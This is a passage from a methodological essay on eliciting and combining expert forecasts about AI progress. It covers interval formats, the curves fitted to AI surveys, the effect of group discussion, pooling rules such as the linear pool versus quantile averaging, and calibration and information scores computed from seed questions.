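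Their participants were 45 epidemiologists and public-health experts in two studies and 34 ecologists and biologists in a third, all answering questions from their own fields. Overall, their 80% intervals contained the true value 68.1% of the time (margin of error about 60% to 77%). Speirs-Bridge and colleagues call this a substantial improvement on previous studies, but those studies used different experts and questions. In the two studies that compared the formats directly, the four-step question did better by 0.61 standard deviations (95% interval 0.04 to 1.18), so the true benefit could be almost nothing or very large.

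None of these formats can be counted on to remove overprecision. If errors are normally distributed, the four-step intervals would still have to be about 29% wider to remove it, and the bin intervals for election years about 37% wider. The bins didn't place the middle of the interval significantly closer to the truth in any of the three experiments, so they can't be relied on to correct location errors.

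### Turning 70% confidence into a 90% interval

Experts who answer a four-step question choose different confidence levels, so an analyst has to convert their ranges before comparing them. Suppose someone forecasts a benchmark score with a low of 30%, a high of 55% and a best guess of 40%, and is 70% confident in the range. The simplest conversion, common in IDEA studies, stretches each side in proportion to the confidence level. With a best guess $b$, limits $l$ and $u$, and confidence $c$ in percent, the 90% interval runs from

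$$b - (b-l)\times\frac{90}{c} \quad\text{to}\quad b + (u-b)\times\frac{90}{c}.$$

Here the multiplier is 90/70, or about 1.29, and the new interval runs from 27% to 59%.

The rule assumes that each further point of score adds the same amount of probability, as though the expert's belief were flat on each side of the best guess. Stretched to 100% confidence, the interval ends at 61%, so the rule treats any higher score as impossible. The expert never said that. Other shapes fit the same four numbers and give wider intervals:

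| Shape on each side of the best guess | Multiplier | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1.29 | 27% to 59% |
| Normal | 1.59 | 24% to 64% |
| Student t, three degrees of freedom | 1.88 | 21% to 68% |

If the expert's beliefs followed a normal distribution, the interval from the simple rule would contain only 82% of their probability. An analyst who uses that rule could therefore make a forecast too narrow even if the expert was calibrated. The conversion also matters for the 68.1% coverage in the original studies, because the experts chose their own confidence levels and their 80% intervals presumably came from a similar rule. Asking the expert for a range they are 90% confident in would be safer, as would showing them the converted range and asking again.

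### The parts of the forecast that surveys leave blank

The best-known AI surveys depend even more on the analyst's choice of curve. LEAP usually asks for three quartiles, so the analyst has to fill in the outer half of each forecast. Asking only for quartiles has some merit, since people may be better at 50% intervals than at 90% ones. Budescu and Du (2007) found 90% intervals too narrow, 70% intervals about right and 50% intervals too wide.

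Murphy and colleagues use a beta curve if the quantity has both a lower and an upper limit, and a gamma curve if it has only one. If a panelist's quartiles for a benchmark score are about 29%, 39% and 50%, a beta curve fitted to them puts the chance of a score above 72% at about 1 in 55. A heavier-tailed curve through the same median and upper quartile (Student t with three degrees of freedom) puts it at about 1 in 19. The panelist's answer gives no reason to prefer either curve.

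Panelists also have no financial reason to think about the difference. LEAP bases its accuracy prizes on the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, so a panelist's best strategy is to report those three truthfully, whatever they believe about more extreme outcomes. Adding the 5th and 95th percentiles would fix this, but it would lengthen a survey of five or six questions that already takes the median expert 44 minutes.

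AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers about when future milestones will arrive, compared two question formats in its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). A random half gave the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible by certain years. One milestone was high-level machine intelligence, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers who named years put a 50% chance of this 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away.

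*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the median response to each question, which gives a better idea of what the format changed. Among researchers who named years, the median was 5 years for a 10% chance and 20 years for a 50% chance. Among those who gave probabilities, it was 10% for 10 years and 50% for 40 years. Both times were twice as long in the second group, but the time to a 50% chance was four times the time to a 10% chance in each. These medians come from different people, so they aren't anyone's forecast, but they suggest that the format moved the forecast without making its lower half proportionally wider or narrower.

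A change of wording had an even larger effect. Other researchers in the same survey were asked when every occupation, rather than every task, would be automated. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although the two events are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate and give the two sets of answers equal weight. If a question shifts forecasts too early or too late, the error is hard to detect because everyone who answers that version may share it.

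The fitted curve can also differ from a respondent's answers. AI Impacts fitted a gamma curve to each person's three answers, but a gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers and usually can't pass through three points. Adamczewski found that in the worst 15% or so of cases, the curve missed the 10% or 90% point badly. One researcher gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, which reduced the chance of it taking longer from 10% to 0.02%.

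This happened because the fitting method minimised the squared error in probability, which treats a change from 90% to 99.98% like a change from 50% to 60%, although the first is far larger in odds. Adamczewski recommends either a more flexible curve that passes through all three points or log loss, which in this example penalises the first error about 26 times as heavily as the second.

The choice of curve barely changed the survey's combined forecast, probably because most of the individual fits were acceptable. The choice would matter to anyone who used the fitted curves to check whether particular researchers were calibrated. A researcher could give late dates plenty of probability and still get a poor score because of the fitted curve.

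### Does discussion make forecasts too narrow?

Few AI studies that use these protocols could show a change in interval width, because many don't collect intervals. Sarma and colleagues cite a review of 13 Delphi studies on AI futures conducted between 2014 and 2024. In a more recent Delphi study, *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), European experts rated statements about AI policy for qualities such as feasibility and desirability. Such ratings can show whether the experts agree, but they don't include a range that could be too narrow.

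*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came closer to a forecast. In three rounds between September and November 2025, 272 experts assessed AI risks and saw histograms of the group's earlier answers. For severity, each expert spread probability over five categories, like the bins in Haran's experiments, because a single choice would have hidden their uncertainty. For other ratings, the organisers declared a consensus when at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. This rule measures agreement, which is little evidence of whether each expert allowed enough for surprising outcomes.

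SaferAI used the four-step question in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a study in which nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would affect the parts of a ransomware attack. The experts gave ranges, discussed them in an online workshop run by superforecasters, and then gave a second set. Their confidence differed greatly, and their estimates varied more for AI that could solve harder tasks. The study's summary of its results doesn't report whether the ranges widened or narrowed between rounds.

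The format could require 50 sets of estimates from each expert for one attack model. Murray and colleagues also tried language models in place of the experts, but the models' estimates showed less uncertainty than people's, especially about more capable AI. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the analysts fitted a curve with a fixed maximum. This rules out absurd values but also gives no probability to anything above the maximum.

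*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier pilot, including participants' answers from before and after discussion. Participants estimated the chance that a criminal group would succeed in creating malware with the help of a language model. For each question, they were told the hardest hacking task the model could solve, and they were given 25% as the chance without a model. Two groups worked separately with the same material. The table shows the lowest and highest answers in each group on four of the five tasks, from easiest to hardest.

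| Task | Group A before | Group A after | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 27–35% | 28–29% | 25–75% | 25.5–30% |
| Network Tools | 35–55% | 35–45% | 25–30% | 27–28% |
| Unbreakable | 30–50% | 32–45% | 30% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 40–60% | 55–60% | 32–35% | 33% |

On the last of these tasks, group A's answers moved to within five points of each other and both members of group B chose 33%, but the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 points to 25. Either group's answers alone would have made the question look nearly settled. Group A had come to believe that solving hard puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills, while group B thought the puzzles were too unlike real malware development to matter much.

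These were single probabilities from very few people, so they don't show how anyone's interval changed, but they do show that experts can converge without new evidence about which view is right. An analyst who used the spread of answers in one group to measure uncertainty would have gotten a range that was far too narrow.

Discussion can also improve forecasts while narrowing them, by clearing up misunderstandings of the question. One member of group B began at 75% on the easiest task, where everyone else was at 35% or below, and moved to 30% after the discussion. Murray and colleagues report that some participants had understood the early questions differently from the rest.

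Williams and colleagues found signs of the same thing with SHELF. Three specialists in motor neurone disease answered ten questions alone, then again as a group. The agreed distributions tended to be narrower than an equal-weight average of the individual ones, but they scored better on all three measures of accuracy. On four questions whose answers were rates per 100,000 people, one expert had been far from the others and moved closer after talking to them. On two questions where everyone's estimate had been too high, the group's midpoints were closer to the truth than the individual ones because the experts had reconsidered the period in question. A study of three experts and ten questions is weak evidence that the group's ranges were wide enough.

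Whether a group should narrow its forecast depends on why its members disagree. If they discover that they have been using different definitions or units, they should narrow it. If they disagree about whether a fast trend will continue, and the discussion brings no new evidence, their interval should still cover both possibilities. A facilitator can help by asking each expert what they would expect if the other side were right. Experts using IDEA already give answers before and after the discussion, so researchers could compare both sets of intervals with the outcomes with little extra work.

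## What does averaging experts do to the tails?

Readers of a survey usually want a single forecast, which the organisers can produce by averaging the experts' forecasts. There are several ways to average them, and when experts disagree, one method can give a range more than twice as wide as another from the same answers.

### Four ways to combine forecasts

Let $F_i(x)$ be the probability that expert $i$ gives to an outcome of $x$ or less. A linear pool averages these probabilities at each value of $x$. For $n$ experts with equal weight,

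$$F(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(x).$$

If one expert gives a 10% chance of a score of 50 or less and another gives 30%, their equally weighted average is 20%. Experts can instead be given unequal weights, such as weights based on how well they answer seed questions.

Quantile averaging works on the values instead of the probabilities. Let $Q_i(p)$ be expert $i$'s value at probability level $p$, so that $Q_i(0.9)$ is their 90th percentile. Then

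$$Q(p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(p).$$

If two experts' 90th percentiles are 55 and 75, quantile averaging gives a combined 90th percentile of 65. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (Taylor and Meng, 2023) calls the linear pool vertical averaging and quantile averaging horizontal averaging, after the direction in which each method averages the experts' curves on a plot. Quantile averaging is easier with survey data because it needs only the quantiles the experts gave. For a linear pool, the analyst first has to fit a full curve to each expert's answers.

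The median forecast uses the middle expert's probability at each value of $x$:

$$F(x) = \text{median}\{F_1(x), \dots, F_n(x)\}.$$

*Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (Hora et al., 2013) shows that, under certain conditions, taking the median of the experts' quantiles gives the same curve as taking the median of their probabilities, so it doesn't matter whether the distributions are combined horizontally or vertically.

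People mostly use the geometric mean of odds for yes/no questions. It converts each probability $p_i$ to odds, multiplies the odds together and takes the $n$th root:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}.$$

The geometric mean of odds gives extreme forecasts much more influence than the ordinary average does. In an example from Adamczewski, forecasts of 1% and 10% have an ordinary average of 5.5% and a geometric mean of odds of about 3.2%. If the 1% forecast falls to 0.1%, the ordinary average falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric mean falls to 1.0%. The larger drop is reasonable if the person who said 0.1% had good grounds for being so sure, but not if they were overconfident. The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* recommends the ordinary average for someone who would trust either expert but doesn't know which one to trust.

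### Two experts, 30 points apart

Suppose two experts forecast a benchmark score. Both use normal curves with a standard deviation of 5, but one is centred on 40 and the other on 70. The law of total variance gives the variance of their linear pool. If expert $i$'s forecast has mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means,

$$\text{Var} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i^2}_{\text{uncertainty within experts}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{disagreement between experts}}.$$

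The variance within each expert's forecast is 25. Disagreement between the experts adds 225, because each expert's centre is 15 points from the average of 55. The pool's total variance is therefore 250, and its standard deviation is 15.8, about three times that of either expert.

Quantile averaging gives a normal curve centred on 55 with a standard deviation of 5. Roger Cooke, who devised the classical model, proves in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (2022) that the spread of a quantile average doesn't depend on how far apart the experts' central estimates are. If the experts had been centred on 54 and 56 instead, the combined forecast would have been the same.

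| Rule | 90% range | Chance of a score above 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 34 to 76 | 49% |
| Quantile averaging | 47 to 63 | 16% |
| Geometric mean of odds, applied at each score | 51 to 59 | 4% |

The geometric mean of the two experts' odds gives a narrower range than either expert gave alone. For example, the expert with the higher forecast puts the odds of a score of 47 or lower at roughly 1 in 470,000, which outweighs the other expert's 92% in the average.

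Neither expert would accept the quantile average, because it puts 90% probability on a score between 47 and 63, a range that each of them gives only about a 9% chance. The linear pool keeps both experts' views, including their shared belief that a score between 50 and 60 is very unlikely.

The 30-point gap between the two experts' centres also means that at least one of them is probably overprecise. If both were calibrated and their errors were independent, the difference would have a standard deviation of about 7 points, and the gap is more than four times that. The combined forecast should therefore be wider than either expert's.

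In a larger group, the tail of a linear pool can depend on one person. If nine experts are centred on 40 and a tenth on 70, all with a standard deviation of 5, the pool's 95th percentile is 70, compared with 51 for the quantile average and 48 for the median forecast. Only the pool gives a serious chance of a score near 70. This is useful if the tenth expert has noticed something the others missed, but misleading if they misread the question.

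### Why a pool of calibrated experts is too wide

Hora showed in *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities* (2004) that combining well-calibrated experts in a linear pool can only make calibration worse. Ranjan and Gneiting similarly found in *Combining probability forecasts* (2010) that a weighted average of distinct, calibrated probability forecasts is never calibrated.

*Combining predictive distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2013) gives a short proof that also shows the direction of the error. The pool averages the experts' cumulative probabilities, so the outcome's percentile in the pool is the average of its percentiles in the experts' forecasts. If the outcome is at one expert's 4th percentile and another's 20th, it is at the pool's 12th, which puts it outside the first expert's 80% interval but inside the pool's.

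If experts are calibrated, the true answers to many questions fall evenly across the percentiles of each expert's forecasts. Averaging the experts' probabilities also averages the percentiles at which each true answer falls. Unless the experts' percentiles always coincide, the averages are near 0 or 100 less often and cluster in the middle, producing the humped histogram of a forecast that is too wide.

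The same averaging helps when experts are overprecise. True values too often fall near the 0th or 100th percentile of these experts' individual distributions, and averaging the distributions moves those percentiles toward the middle. Using data from training exercises, Hora found that calibration improved quickly as the number of experts rose from one to five or six, and only modestly beyond that.

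How much pooling helps depends on whether the experts make different errors. The table shows the coverage of 80% intervals for two experts whose errors are normally distributed and equally large on average.

| Experts' intervals | Correlation of their errors | One expert | Quantile averaging | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right width | 0 | 80% | 93% | 96% |
| Half the right width | 0 | 48% | 64% | 80% |
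| Half the right width | 0.8 | 48% | 50% | 57% |
| Half the right width | 1 | 48% | 48% | 48% |

If the experts' errors are independent and their intervals are half the right width, the linear pool happens to correct the intervals almost exactly. Quantile averaging doesn't widen the intervals, but it also improves their coverage, because the experts' errors partly cancel and the centre moves closer to the truth. When the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the linear pool makes up only about a quarter of the shortfall. If the experts always make the same error, neither rule changes anything.

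Quantile averaging does not fully fix the linear pool's flaw, as the top row of the table shows. Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, proves that it can be better calibrated than the linear pool but that, like the linear pool, it fails a stricter test. The test requires that whenever a forecaster issues a particular distribution, outcomes follow that distribution. Averaging the quantiles of forecasts that pass this test produces a forecast that fails it.

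AI forecasters probably make strongly correlated errors, because they study the same charts and announcements. On LEAP's question about METR's 80% time horizon, experts, superforecasters and the public gave nearly the same median. If the outcome is far above that median, averaging the three groups' medians will not have helped. Pooling individual forecasts could still have widened the range, but only as far as people within the groups disagreed.

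### When each rule does better

A quantile average works better than a linear pool when both experts are partly right, but worse when only one is right. If the two experts are at 40 and 70 and the result is 55, the quantile average's 90% range has an interval score of 16 and the pool's has 43, where lower is better. If the result is 70, the quantile average's interval score rises to about 152, while the pool's is still 43.

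Forecasts of AI time horizons often involve the second kind of disagreement, between experts who expect the faster trend to continue and experts who don't. Averaging their quantiles repeats the mistake of individual forecasters who settled on a middle rate.

The quantile average also depends on the scale. If two experts' medians are 16 and 96 hours, the average is 56 hours on a linear scale and 39 hours on a logarithmic scale. The linear pool is the same on either scale, because converting hours to logarithms doesn't change the probability an expert gives to any outcome.

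The largest comparison from structured expert judgment favours the linear pool. Cooke used 49 studies conducted since 2006, in which 530 experts answered 580 questions with known answers, and tested whether the combined forecast's hits and misses in each study were plausible for a calibrated forecaster. At the 5% level, the quantile average failed in 28 studies and the equally weighted linear pool in two, about as many as a calibrated forecaster would fail by chance.

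These studies favored the linear pool, since only 26% of the individual experts passed the same test. The test treats questions as independent, and Calleo found that this makes it reject too many calibrated forecasters. The count of 28 rejections may therefore be somewhat inflated, although the linear pool was tested on the same questions. The quantile average did better on the test in 11 of the 49 studies. The linear pool was also much less informative. Its concentration score averaged 0.49, compared with 1.03 for the quantile average.

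*Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013), by contrast, found that averaging quantiles did better than the linear pool, which averages probabilities, on professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation. This held both when the linear pool was too wide and when it was too narrow. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, cites a study in which quantile averaging also did better when the individual forecasts had large biases. If the biases run in opposite directions, averaging the quantiles can cancel them without making the forecast wider.

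Results from other fields are mixed. Taylor and Meng list two studies of electricity prices that favour the linear pool and one that favours quantile averaging, while a study of wave heights found little difference. Taylor and Meng propose a compromise that averages the curves along a diagonal whose angle is chosen from past results.

Another option is to keep the linear pool and correct its width. Gneiting and Ranjan describe a version that multiplies the spread of each forecast by a constant before pooling. In one set of weather forecasts, the best constant was between 0.65 and 1.03, so the forecasts usually had to be narrowed. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) lists other methods that reshape the pooled curve after pooling. All these methods need comparable forecasts with known outcomes, and AI forecasting has few.

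Without that record, the choice depends on how well calibrated the individual experts seem. On benchmarks, the AI Digest participants' ranges contained the outcome about as often as they were meant to, so a linear pool of their forecasts would probably have been too wide. On the programming question, Carlini's readers gave ranges that were too narrow and disagreed widely, so a linear pool would have corrected at least some of their overprecision. If a panel has no track record, the linear pool seems the better default for anyone who mainly wants to avoid surprises, because experts' ranges are more often too narrow than too wide.

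### Mean and median forecasts of AI timelines

The published results of the AI Impacts survey come from a linear pool. For the question about all tasks, AI Impacts averaged the gamma curves for 1,714 responses.

Adamczewski also calculated the median forecast from the same fitted curves, so only the combining rule changed. The median forecast was more concentrated than the mean on all six questions, which covered the automation of all tasks, all occupations, and four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver. It gave lower probabilities of automation by early dates and higher probabilities by later ones, so it left less chance of automation coming very early or very late.

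The median forecast can be close to 0% or 100% even when the group is deeply divided. The researchers' probabilities that all occupations will be automated by the 2080s or 2090s form two clusters, one near zero and one near 100%. Suppose 55 of 100 researchers are near zero for a certain year and 45 are near 100%. The mean is about 45%, and the median is near zero. If six of them move to the upper cluster for a slightly later year, the mean rises to about 51%, but the median jumps to nearly 100%. The combined forecast then seems to imply that automation will almost certainly happen between those two years, although hardly anyone in the group may believe that.

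Adamczewski's headline forecast, which uses the median, gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, a gap of 55 years. The original method gives a gap of 79 years for tasks (2031 to 2110) and 792 years for occupations (2051 to 2843). These figures don't isolate the effect of the median, because Adamczewski's forecast also merges the two questions and uses a more flexible curve. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement and chose it mainly because it gives the same result whether it is applied to probabilities or to years.

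The other two rules failed on this survey. Some researchers were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that all occupations were automated. Their median answer was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000, so a few enormous answers would have determined the quantile average. In a linear pool, each researcher who gave such an answer counts only as one person who thinks automation is extremely far off.

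The geometric mean of odds failed because many fitted curves were practically at 0% or 100% in any given year, and a single probability of zero forces the combined probability to zero, whatever the other forecasts are. Adamczewski tried capping the extreme probabilities, and with limits of roughly 10% and 90%, the result was close to the linear pool. The linear pool therefore treats a researcher who gives a 0.1% chance much like one who gives 10%, which protects it from overconfident answers but discards some information.

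### What a headline median leaves out

LEAP's reports usually lead with the median expert's central forecast, but Murphy and colleagues also calculate linear pools to measure how much the experts' views vary. Across all questions that asked for a range, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation and uncertainty within experts for 49%. On a question with that split, the pool's standard deviation is about 1.4 times what it would be without disagreement. That is a substantial correction, but it would be too small if the experts' own intervals were half the right width, because they would need to be twice as wide.

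The experts forecast the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030. The median expert's central forecast was 18%, and the median 25th and 75th percentiles were 9% and 28%. In the linear pool, the middle half of the distribution ran from 7.3% to 34.6%, about 44% wider than the range from 9% to 28%.

The range grew more at the top (6.6 points) than at the bottom (1.7 points). The pool gives a 25% chance that the share of assisted hours will exceed 34.6%, nearly twice the headline figure. The pattern is similar for AI-discovered drugs' share of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040. The medians of the experts' lower and upper quartiles were 10% and 43%, while the pool's quartiles were 8.4% and 53.8%.

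Experts also disagree more as their forecasts reach further ahead. The pool's standard deviation for work hours was 5.7 percentage points for 2025 and 22 for 2030, while the share of the variance that came from disagreement rose from 35% to 47%. The standard deviation from disagreement alone therefore rose from about 3 points to 15. A headline that gives only the median for each year shows a steady rise but omits this growing disagreement.

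Murphy and colleagues warn that their pooling method isn't necessarily the most accurate way to combine the forecasts. Forecasters may also disagree because they read a question differently. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI tutoring in schools because forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways. In a linear pool, that confusion would have shown up as uncertainty about the future.

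Earlier plots of the AI Impacts results showed a 95% confidence band around the average curve, which can mislead readers about how much the researchers disagreed. The band shows how precisely the survey measured the average, and it is narrow because so many researchers answered. Adamczewski points out that a band containing 95% of the individual researchers' curves would cover almost the entire plot.

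Adamczewski suggests that even a one-sentence summary should give two points on the curve, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A longer summary should also say how much the experts disagreed. For 2048, the middle half gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. Without that range, a reader couldn't tell this group from one in which everyone answered 20%.

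## How do seed questions measure an expert's calibration?

A pool with equal weights gives a careless forecaster as much influence as a careful one. The classical model is designed to tell them apart with seed questions, whose answers the analyst already knows or will soon learn. Every expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each seed question, as they do for the target questions that the study is about. The analyst then calculates a calibration score and an information score for each expert. These scores determine the experts' weights and also test whether their ranges can be trusted.

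### The calibration score

Three percentiles divide the possible outcomes into four bins. If the expert is calibrated, 5% of outcomes should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th, and 5% above the 95th. Call these probabilities $p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)$, and let $s$ be the shares of the $N$ seeds that actually landed in each bin. The distance between them is

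$$I(s,p) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k},$$

where an empty bin adds nothing. It is zero when the shares match the probabilities exactly and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is

$$P\left(\chi^2_3 > 2N\,I(s,p)\right),$$

the chance that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds $2N\,I(s,p)$. This is roughly the chance that a calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck, provided the seeds are independent. A high score is good.

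Suppose there are ten seeds and the outcomes fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 across the bins. The two outer bins contribute $2 \times 0.1\ln 2 = 0.139$ and the two inner ones $2 \times 0.4\ln(0.4/0.45) = -0.094$, so $I$ is 0.044. Multiplying by 20 gives 0.89, and the score is 0.83. No expert can score higher with ten seeds, because a perfect match would require 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5 outcomes in the bins. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, note that a perfect score of 1 requires at least 20 seeds.

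Now suppose the four bins, from lowest to highest, contain 1, 2, 3 and 4 outcomes, which is typical of someone who underestimates. The four terms are 0.069, −0.162, −0.122 and 0.832, which sum to 0.617. Multiplying by 20 gives 12.3, and the score drops to 0.006. The drop comes almost entirely from the top bin, which contains four outcomes when the expert's percentiles implied an average of 0.5.

The table adds some other patterns. The descriptions assume normally distributed errors.

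| Outcomes in the four bins | What would typically produce this | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | Calibrated forecasts | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | Intervals far too wide | 0.55 |
| 0, 2, 6, 2 | Right width, centred too low by a quarter of the interval | 0.12 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | Well centred, half the right width | 0.10 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | Centred too low and about half the right width | 0.006 |
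| 3, 2, 2, 3 | Well centred, a third of the right width | 0.002 |

An expert's score falls if their ranges are too narrow or if their forecasts are consistently too high or too low, but the score doesn't show which error they made. The experts who scored 0.12 and 0.10 are nearly tied, yet one should raise the centre of their forecasts and the other should widen their ranges. Reversing the order of the bins doesn't change the score either, so an expert who overestimated as much as the 0.006 expert underestimated would also score 0.006. To find out what went wrong, an analyst has to look at the counts in the four bins.

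The score also doesn't depend on how far outside the interval an outcome fell. The Hypermind crowd's large miss on MATH in 2022 would count as one outcome in the top bin, just as a miss by a single point would. A good score is therefore evidence that the 5th and 95th percentiles are about right, but not about the shape of the tails beyond them.

Small differences between good scores mean little. Hanea and Nane compare two experts whose answers on ten seeds differed only in that one expert's medians were exactly right on four of them. An outcome equal to the median counts as falling in the bin below it, so the exact medians changed this expert's bin counts to 1, 6, 2 and 1 and lowered the score from 0.83 to 0.39. Hanea and Nane suggest treating any score above about 0.05 as good.

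Most experts have calibration scores below 0.05. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, examined 33 studies conducted between 2006 and March 2015, with 322 experts in fields from volcanology to public health. More than half of the experts scored below 0.005, and about a third scored below 0.0001, but about two-thirds of the studies had two or more experts who scored above 0.05.

### The information score

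The calibration score does little to discourage enormous ranges. An expert who gave an enormous range for every seed question would still score 0.55, as in the second row of the table. If the outcomes kept splitting evenly around the expert's medians, the score would stay above 0.05 until there were about 38 seed questions.

The information score rewards experts for concentrating their probability. The analyst first sets a background range for each question, normally the smallest range that includes every expert's percentiles and the true value, extended by 10% at each end. For a percentage, the analyst can simply use 0 to 100. Let $r_k$ be the fraction of this range that bin $k$ takes up. The expert's information on that question is

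$$\sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{r_k},$$

and the information score is the average over all the seeds. An expert who spreads probability evenly over the whole range gets zero.

An expert can't make up for terrible calibration with very narrow intervals, because information scores vary much less than calibration scores. On a scale from 0 to 100, percentile values of 30, 50 and 70 give an information score of 0.55, and halving the interval to 40, 50 and 60 raises it to about 1.14. According to *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, which assessed a World Health Organization study of food-borne disease, a factor of two is a very noticeable difference in information scores. Calibration scores often differ by factors of thousands.

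The information score depends on how an expert spreads probability within the 90% interval, as well as on the interval's width. In an example from Hanea and Nane, 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of 15, 17 and 75 score 1.15, slightly more than percentiles of 40, 50 and 60, even though the first interval is three times as wide. The expert put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17, which raises the score a lot.

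The information formula can't handle a bin of zero width, which could cause trouble with a new AI benchmark on which every system scores close to zero. Some experts would probably give the same number, say 2%, for their 5th percentile and their median. If the analyst fixed this by moving one of the numbers by a hundred-millionth of a point, the information for that question would rise by about 10, whereas half of the experts in Hanea and Nane's data averaged less than 1.47. Asking the expert to reconsider would be much safer.

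The background range also makes each expert's information score depend on everyone else's answers. If one panelist says that AI systems might complete year-long software tasks by December, the range for that question widens and the other panelists' information scores rise. When the answers span more than four orders of magnitude, analysts usually switch to a logarithmic scale, which limits the effect.

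### What could serve as seeds for AI?

A seed question should test the same skill as the target questions, which general-knowledge questions don't do. Colson and Cooke report that experts do no better on general-knowledge questions than other people, and that the results don't predict performance on questions from the experts' own field. Hanea and Nane consider predictions from the same subject as the targets the most desirable seeds. They consider past results from that subject and predictions about a neighbouring one reasonable compromises, and questions about a neighbouring subject's past a last resort.

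AI has plenty of past results to use as seed questions, but the experts worth asking are likely to remember many of them. An analyst who asks for the best MATH score in June 2022 may be testing who has read about it. Less familiar figures would work better, and Colson and Cooke suggest unpublished data and unusual subgroups of existing data. In AI, an analyst might ask what share of a benchmark's longest tasks a middling model solved. Experts could still look up the answers, so Hanea and Nane recommend that a facilitator work through such questions with each expert in person or by video. That would be hard to do in an online survey such as LEAP, which has several hundred participants.

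Benchmark scores due within a few months avoid both problems. They are close to what *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* calls the paradigmatic seed question, whose answer is unknown when the experts respond but becomes known afterwards. The drawback is that an expert's forecasts of different benchmark scores tend to be right or wrong together.

Held-out evaluations, which test AI systems on unpublished tasks, could also supply seed questions. Sarma and colleagues recommend strict access controls for such test sets to keep the tasks from leaking into training data, and the same secrecy would suit seed questions. An evaluator could run ten existing models on private tasks in law, chemistry and programming, ask experts to predict the scores, and grade their predictions the same week. This would show how well experts know the limits of current systems.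 To test whether they can also judge how fast the next ones will improve, the evaluator would have to keep the questions open until new models arrived.

None of these sources is yet in regular use for the hardest questions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report on estimating risks from AI, calls calibration against known outcomes a key unresolved challenge. It adds that ForecastBench, a platform that compares human and AI forecasters, doesn't yet cover the technical questions most relevant to AI risk.

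The format of the seeds matters as well as their subject. Hanea and Nane argue that seeds should require answers in exactly the same form as the targets. They cite two studies in which experts who were good at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how strongly two quantities were related. A forecaster who does well on benchmark scores hasn't shown that they can predict the year AI will automate a job. LEAP's panelists give quartiles, so their existing forecasts could be scored with four bins of 25% each, but the result wouldn't measure the calibration of their 5th and 95th percentiles.

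### How many seeds are enough?

Most of the studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed used ten seed questions, in line with the original advice of eight to ten. Hanea and Nane now recommend at least 15 for a workshop of a day or more with up to 35 target questions. They base this on experience and acknowledge that nobody has properly studied how many questions experts can answer before they tire. Williams and colleagues cite Bolger and Rowe's calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

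Whether ten seed questions are enough depends on how large an error the analyst needs to detect. If the seeds are independent and errors are normally distributed, an expert whose intervals are half the right width has about a 56% chance of scoring below 0.05, so the test misses nearly half of these overprecise experts. In Calleo's simulations, only 2.9% of calibrated experts scored below 0.05 on ten independent seeds. This is less than the nominal 5% because the chi-square distribution is a poor approximation for so few questions.

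Calleo also simulated experts with 30 independent seeds:

| Width of the expert's intervals, relative to the right width | Chance of a score below 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 96% |
| 65% | 65% |
| 80% | 23% |

Thirty seed questions are enough to detect severe overprecision but not mild overprecision. The pattern is similar for location errors. An expert whose medians are off by half a standard deviation scores below 0.05 in 54% of cases, and one whose medians are off by a full standard deviation does so in 99%.

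Experts' time is the main constraint. At the pace of LEAP's median expert, 15 seeds would take another two hours and 30 would take four. A panel that meets every month could spread the seeds across meetings, and its ordinary questions would become seeds as they resolved.

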